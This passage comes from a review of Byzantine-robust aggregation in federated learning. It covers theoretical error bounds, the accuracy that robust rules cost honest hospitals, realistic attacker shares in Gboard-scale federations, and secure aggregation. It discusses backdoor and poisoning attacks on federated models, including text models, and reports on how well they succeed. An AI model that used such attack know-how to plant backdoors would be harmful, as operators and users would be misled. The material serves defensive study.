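*G* measures how much the honest clients' gradients still disagree at the best model for the group, where their mean gradient *g* is zero. *B* allows more disagreement when *g* is large. Earlier theory used only *G*, but Allouah and colleagues show that no fixed *G* can bound the disagreement even for simple linear regression.

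They proved that for smooth, strongly convex losses, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²).

With *B* = 0, this is the familiar limit of one half. With *B* = 1 it is one third, and with *B* = 2 it is one sixth, so two malicious clients among ten would already be too many. Below the limit, the final loss can still exceed the best possible loss by at least

(1/8*μ*)·*G*²·*f*/(*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*),

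where *μ* is the minimum curvature of the loss. With ten clients and *B* = 1, the last fraction is 0.5 for two malicious clients and 3 for three. Allouah and colleagues also found an algorithm whose error grows at the same rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

More computation does not remove this error. Clients with IID data can make their updates more alike by averaging more examples, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this does not work when clients hold different classes, because the differences come from the data, not from sampling. The error can disappear if *G* is zero, which can happen when a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data. The bounds apply to overall loss, so they can't be used to predict whether a backdoor will succeed.

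### Losing accuracy without an attacker

The tests of centred clipping showed that some rules neglect rare classes even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues compared IID and non-IID data across 20 honest clients, using a version of MNIST in which each class had fewer images than the one before.

| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
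| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

On non-IID data, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned mainly the two or three largest classes, because these rules treated honest clients with rarer classes as outliers.

### Making honest updates more alike

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing are two remedies that average some of the updates together before the server applies a robust rule. Bucketing was introduced with the Mimic attack.

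Karimireddy and colleagues proved that bucketing, which averages updates within random groups of *s* clients, divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by *s* but can also multiply the malicious share of inputs by up to *s*. If two of 20 clients are malicious, groups of two halve the expected squared distance, but up to two of the ten averages contain a malicious update. Groups of four cut the expected squared distance to a quarter, but up to two of the five averages contain a malicious update.

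With bucketing, Krum and the geometric median have an expected squared error of at most a constant times *δρ*², where *δ* is the share of clients that are malicious and *ρ*² is the expected squared distance between two honest updates. The bound therefore shrinks as the malicious share falls. No rule can improve on this rate, so bucketing reduces the error but cannot remove it.

The guarantee for Krum requires fewer than a quarter of the averages to contain malicious updates. When 20% of clients are malicious, as in many experiments, even groups of two could raise that share to 40%. The formula then sets *s* to 1, so no updates are averaged. Bucketing can therefore help Krum most when attackers are rare. This may partly explain bucketing's poor results in the shared benchmarks, although one of them seems to have tested a different procedure.

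*Fixing by Mixing* defines nearest-neighbour mixing as replacing each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, including itself. In the earlier example with updates of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and −5, each honest update becomes 1.25, the mean of the honest updates, and the malicious one becomes −0.4. Krum then outputs 1.25 instead of 1.1.

Mixing helps less if the attacker stays close to the honest clients. If the malicious client sends 0.9, the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 all become 1.075, while 1.3 and 1.6 become 1.25. Krum outputs 1.075, which is the average of every update except 1.6, so the server has left out the honest client with the most unusual update and kept the malicious one.

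In theory, too, mixing improves the guarantee only when malicious clients are rare. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, quote the original result that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from *κ* to at most 8*f*(*κ* + 1)/(*n* − *f*). For Krum with 100 clients, using the bound by Bareilles and colleagues, mixing lowers the guaranteed coefficient from about 5.9 to 1.1 when two clients are malicious. When ten are malicious, mixing raises it from 6.6 to about 6.7, weakening the guarantee slightly. These are upper bounds, so mixing may still help in practice.

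### What robustness costs a small group of hospitals

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight rules on three medical datasets from real institutions, covering heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and skin lesions at six centres.

Several rules do not work with so few clients. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so it is invalid with four hospitals. Bulyan needs seven, so it is invalid in all three federations. With four hospitals and *f* = 1, the trimmed mean averages the middle two values, which is the same as the median. Bucketing also helps little, because grouping six clients in pairs leaves only three averages, and one attacker contaminates one of them.

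The table shows performance when every institution is honest but the server guards against one attacker, with all institutions weighted equally. Heart disease scores are accuracy, and skin lesion scores are accuracy averaged over the classes. Breast cancer scores are the percentage of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by survival.

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
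|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | invalid | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Krum | invalid | 69.0 | 23.2 |

Krum scored 13 points below the plain mean on breast cancer and 26 points below it on skin lesions. On breast cancer, it selected Canada about 73% of the time, although Canada was the smallest region, with only 40 patients in the training data. Centred clipping scored almost as high as the plain mean because it does not exclude any client.

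Malkani found that the distance of an institution's updates from the rest predicted its loss of influence better than the institution's size did. In the heart disease federation, the median gave Switzerland, which had 30 patients, about half of an equal share of the influence. In the skin lesion federation, the median also gave about half of an equal share to the largest centre, whose updates were farther from the others.

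Weighting institutions by the amount of data they hold can give one of them control of the model, although it seems fairer to large ones. In the skin lesion data, the largest of the six centres has 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median is the value at which the total weight reaches half, so for every parameter it is this centre's value. The other five centres have practically no influence even when nobody attacks, and if the largest centre is malicious, it controls the model completely.

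### Separating lost data from attack damage

If a large hospital turns malicious, the model suffers from the attack and also loses that hospital's honest data. Malkani separated the two effects with a control run in which the hospital was absent. The other hospitals trained on exactly the same batches of data in the clean, control and attacked runs, apart from a small exception for random-noise attacks. The total loss then splits as follows:

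attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control).

With the unweighted median, the score was 44.3 when all the skin lesion centres were honest. It fell to 36.8 when the largest centre was absent and to about 33.0 when that centre attacked. Losing the centre's data accounted for 7.5 of the 11.3 points lost, and the attack accounted for the other 3.8. A server that perfectly identified and removed the malicious centre would still have lost the 7.5 points.

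With the weighted median, accuracy fell by 11.4 points when the same centre was absent and by another 25.1 when it attacked, which left the model close to random guessing. Comparing against the control therefore distinguishes a rule that limited the attack from one that failed, although accuracy fell by more than ten points under both.

Multi-Krum can exclude an honest client even when no client is attacking. In clean runs, it always left out an honest centre other than the largest. When the largest centre attacked, the model unexpectedly did 2 points better than when that centre was absent, because Multi-Krum rejected the attacker and included the honest centre it had left out in clean runs.

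The attacks in this comparison were fairly simple, and Malkani left out ALIE because his version of it would have distorted the split. Hidden attacks can also harm one hospital much more than they harm hospitals on average. In the heart disease federation, a version of ALIE lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points with median aggregation, but by only 0.3 points with plain averaging.

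### When the server guesses *f* wrongly

For rules that need the number of malicious clients, Chen and colleagues studied what happens when the server's guess, *f̂*, differs from the true number *f*. If the guess is too low, the error can be unlimited. If it is high enough, no rule that tolerates *f̂* attackers can have a robustness coefficient below

*f̂*/(*n* − *f* − *f̂*).

This limit rises with *f̂*, so guarding against more attackers than there are reduces accuracy. With 16 clients and no attackers, the limit is 0.33 when *f̂* is four and 0.78 when *f̂* is seven.

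Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The malicious clients sent random noise. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two Dirichlet partitions, one where clients' data are very different (alpha = 0.1) and one where they are similar (alpha = 10).

| Server's guess | No attackers, alpha 0.1 | No attackers, alpha 10 | Four attackers, alpha 0.1 | Four attackers, alpha 10 |
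|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Guessing one too few made the model almost useless, while guessing one too many lowered its score by at most five points. Guessing high therefore makes sense when clients are similar, because even a guess of seven lowered the score by only about two points. When clients were very different, the same guess lowered it by 22 points even though nobody was attacking.

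The collapse in accuracy when the server guesses too few attackers depends partly on the attack. Large random values do great harm if even one remains, whereas an attacker who stays within the honest range can get past the trimmed mean even when the guess is right. A server that samples its clients can avoid ever guessing too low only by preparing for the round with the most attackers, which lowers accuracy in all the others.

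## Would the attacks and the defences work in a deployed system?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker controlled 10% to 20% of the clients and the server could read every update. A deployed system may meet neither condition. In a federation of millions of phones, untargeted attacks are probably much less dangerous than in the benchmarks. There is less reason to think this about backdoors or small federations. Several defences also need information that the operator of a large federation may not have.

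### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most about 0.1% of the clients in a large federation, or completely take over at most about 0.01%. Gboard, Google's keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or break into other people's, avoid anti-malware software, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. An attacker with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

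These limits are expert judgements based on surveys and discussions, not measurements of real attacks. They also assume that the operator can keep out fake devices. *MPAF* (2022) points out that an attacker can emulate many Android devices on one PC instead of breaking into phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes a hybrid attack that uses a few compromised devices to launch very many fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before using federated learning.

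An attacker interested in one language would need far fewer phones than the total number of Gboard users suggests, because Gboard has separate models for different languages and places. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimate that between 0.8 million and 16.6 million devices are available for each model. At the price above, 0.01% of the smallest population (80 phones) would cost about $2,000 and 1% (8,000 phones) would cost about $200,000, plus the cost of engineering.

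### Untargeted attacks in large federations

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested their realistic shares in three simulated federations with non-IID data. For FEMNIST, they divided the handwriting of 3,400 people among 34,000 clients. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the server used the plain mean.

| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% send malicious updates |
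|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for malicious updates. The share of 0.01% is also hard to interpret for CIFAR-10, where it amounts to a tenth of a client.

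The plain mean did well mainly because the server rarely drew a malicious client. In the FEMNIST test, the server drew 25,000 clients over the whole of training, and with 0.01% of clients malicious, only two or three of those drawn would be malicious. But the attacker multiplied the malicious update by a huge constant, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model stopped learning as soon as the server selected a single malicious client. They report the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so a model could score 73.4% and be useless by the last round. An operator could restore an earlier saved version, but would still have to stop the next attack.

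The evidence for defences that need little computation is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these shares reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5% with norm clipping. Norm clipping also needs much less computation than Multi-Krum, which matters when a round may have 5,000 clients.

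When attacks are rare, an aggregation rule's accuracy without an attack matters more. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, norm clipping and the trimmed mean matched the plain mean's accuracy of 86.6%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Few operators would accept Krum's loss of accuracy to guard against a rare attack.

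Khan and colleagues ran a larger test on text from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Each of its 342,477 users was a client. The server drew 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds and used the Adam optimiser. The Fang attack did substantial harm when 20% of clients were malicious, but an attacker would have to take over about 60,000 devices to reach that share, based on Khan and colleagues' rounded count of 300,000 clients. When less than 5% of clients were malicious, the attack did not affect the plain mean.

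This result depends on the attack as well as on the size of the federation. With 2% malicious clients, about 64% of rounds would include at least one, so the server must have averaged many malicious updates without harm. Those updates were probably not very large, and Adam may have limited their effect, because it scales each step by the size of recent updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attacker sent far larger updates and did harm with 0.01% malicious clients. Khan and colleagues' test does not show that a plain mean is safe with 2%.

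### Backdoors and small federations

Neither of these tests included backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, although it has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an undefended system. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats backdoors as the more serious threat because a few malicious clients may be enough to plant one and ordinary accuracy hardly changes. *DOPA* (2025) reports a backdoor attack that works with a single malicious client that seldom takes part.

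A lasting backdoor would also suit an attacker whose clients the server rarely selects. However, Dao and colleagues measured how long backdoors last after giving the attacker 10% of the clients and 300 rounds to plant each one. Their results do not show whether 0.01% of the clients would be enough.

One malicious member is a large share of a small federation, 25% with four hospitals and 17% with six. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider malicious updates unlikely there, because banks and hospitals are bound by contract and have professionally maintained software. They tested only data poisoning by the institutions' users, with 50 institutions, and found that it had no effect even on the plain mean. They did not test a hacked or dishonest institution, so their view that one is unlikely rests on an argument about incentives. A hospital can also send harmful updates by accident, such as through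 a software fault, and contracts do little to prevent that.

### A test of backdoors under more practical conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. In each round, the server drew ten of the 100 clients at random and combined their updates with FedAvg, without any defence. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. In the "practical" setting, clients had non-IID data (a Dirichlet partition with alpha 0.9) and different computing speeds, and some failed to upload their updates. In the "ideal" setting, devices and connections were uniform, and data were IID except for FEMNIST.

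They averaged the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds, so that one lucky round could not decide the result. In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets, and the share of malicious clients made little difference. In the practical setting, success varied much more:

- On Texas100, a table of hospital records, the edge-case attack still worked consistently, but DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker.
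- On Purchase100, a table of shopping records, DBA reached a high success rate at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice.
- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still had high success rates.

Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests overstate the danger but that backdoors remain a real threat. Even the lowest share of malicious clients they tested, 1%, is a hundred times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for malicious updates. Chen and colleagues tested no defence, so their results cannot show which attacks an aggregation rule would have stopped.

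Their calculations about random selection need some care. To have at least four malicious clients among the ten selected in 99% of rounds, an attacker would need 71 of the 100 clients. But 40 would give four per round on average, and many attacks need fewer. They also put the chance of attacking in five successive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance for one particular client. An attacker with ten clients would have at least one selected in about two-thirds of rounds, and in all of five successive rounds about 13% of the time.

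### Comparing updates that the server must not see

An individual update can reveal private information about a client's data. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret number, say 40. One adds it to its update of 1.0 and sends 41.0, and the other subtracts it from its update of 1.1 and sends −38.9. The server adds these to get the correct total, 2.1, without learning either update.

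The same protection prevents the server from running most robust rules. Krum needs the distances between updates, the median needs their order, and FLTrust needs each update's angle to the reference. Even norm clipping needs a way to check each update's length.

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) combines robust rules with encryption by using two or more servers. The servers jointly generate a secret random factor and publish it in encrypted form. Each client divides its update into parts, multiplies them by this factor under encryption and sends one part to each server. The servers calculate on the encrypted numbers and jointly decrypt only the results, which are disguised by the factor. The factor scales all distances equally, so their order doesn't change and Krum makes the same choice. Updates stay private as long as one server is honest.

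The table gives the amount of communication in gigabytes with two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters. Kasyap and colleagues simulated the clients and servers on one computer with 112 logical processors.

| Clients | Limit on L2 norm | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
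| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

FLTrust compares each client with one reference, so its overhead doubles when the number of clients doubles. Krum compares every pair of clients, so its overhead should roughly quadruple, as it does between 50 and 100 clients. From 100 to 200 clients it only doubles, to 26.18 GB, whereas quadrupling again would give about 52 GB. The figures also seem to leave out what clients upload. In a related test, each client sent about 10 MB, which would add about 2 GB for 200 clients.

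A round of Gboard training has at least 6,500 clients. At the 100-client rates, a round that size would need about 56 TB with Krum and about 17 GB with FLTrust. These figures are for a model much smaller than Gboard's models, which have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Krum is therefore impractical at that scale with this method, while FLTrust might be feasible. In one version of the FLTrust procedure, each client reports the length of its own update, which a malicious client could misstate, but the servers can calculate the length themselves.

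### Returning clients and trusted data

CONTRA's reputations, FLDetector's predictions and client momentum all depend on clients that take part repeatedly. In Khan and colleagues' Stack Overflow test, the server selected clients 75,000 times from a pool of 342,477 users, so about 80% of them would never have taken part. They consider FLDetector unsuitable for federations where clients rarely return. They estimate that storing every client's updates from one slow MNIST training run takes about 200 GB.

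Privacy protection makes a client's history even shorter. Gboard's privacy guarantee is stronger when a phone's contributions are further apart, so a timer keeps each phone from returning too soon. For one Spanish model, Xu and colleagues report a gap of at least 313 rounds, which means no phone could take part more than ten times in 3,000 rounds. Selecting clients by reputation, as CONTRA does, would also be difficult because the server can use only the phones that are available.

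FLTrust works without returning clients but needs a root dataset. Khan and colleagues chose defences that work without one because a real server might not have it. Some operators do have related public data. Google trained its Gboard models on public web text before federated training, which saved about 1,000 rounds. But web text may differ from what people type on their phones, and FLTrust can fail when its root data are unrepresentative.

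### What deployed systems are known to use

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, wrote in 2021 that averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated learning applications used in practice. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms. Three of them (IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower) offer Krum or Bulyan, and seven support secure aggregation. Several of the 14 are only simulators, and a platform may include a rule that no operator uses.

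Google has published the most detail about a deployed system. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) confirms that Google has used federated learning with secure aggregation and differential privacy. According to Xu and colleagues, Google trained more than twenty Gboard language models by clipping each update, averaging the updates and adding noise. It also used secure aggregation for two of these models. For a British English model, the clipping bound was 5 and the noise multiplier was 7, so the typical noise in a single parameter was seven times the largest contribution a clipped client could make. This noise would hide one client's influence, but not necessarily that of many clients over many rounds.

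This clipping is meant to protect privacy, and it may not stop an attacker who controls the device. In the published algorithms, each client's own software clips its update. A malicious client could skip that step, and under secure aggregation the server would see only the total. The tests of norm clipping assumed that the server could enforce the limit, so their results do not apply directly when clients clip their own updates.

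Google has since changed the system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a version now in production for Gboard. Phones upload encrypted data, which the server can process only inside trusted execution environments, protected hardware that runs approved programs. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) lists such hardware as one way to hide individual updates from the operator. In principle, an approved program could compare clients' updates without revealing them to Google, which would avoid much of the extra computation needed to work on encrypted numbers. The abstract of the 2026 paper describes privacy guarantees but does not mention a rule against malicious clients. According to the abstract, outsiders can inspect public logs of the permitted programs, so if Google added a robust rule, attackers might be able to find out which one.
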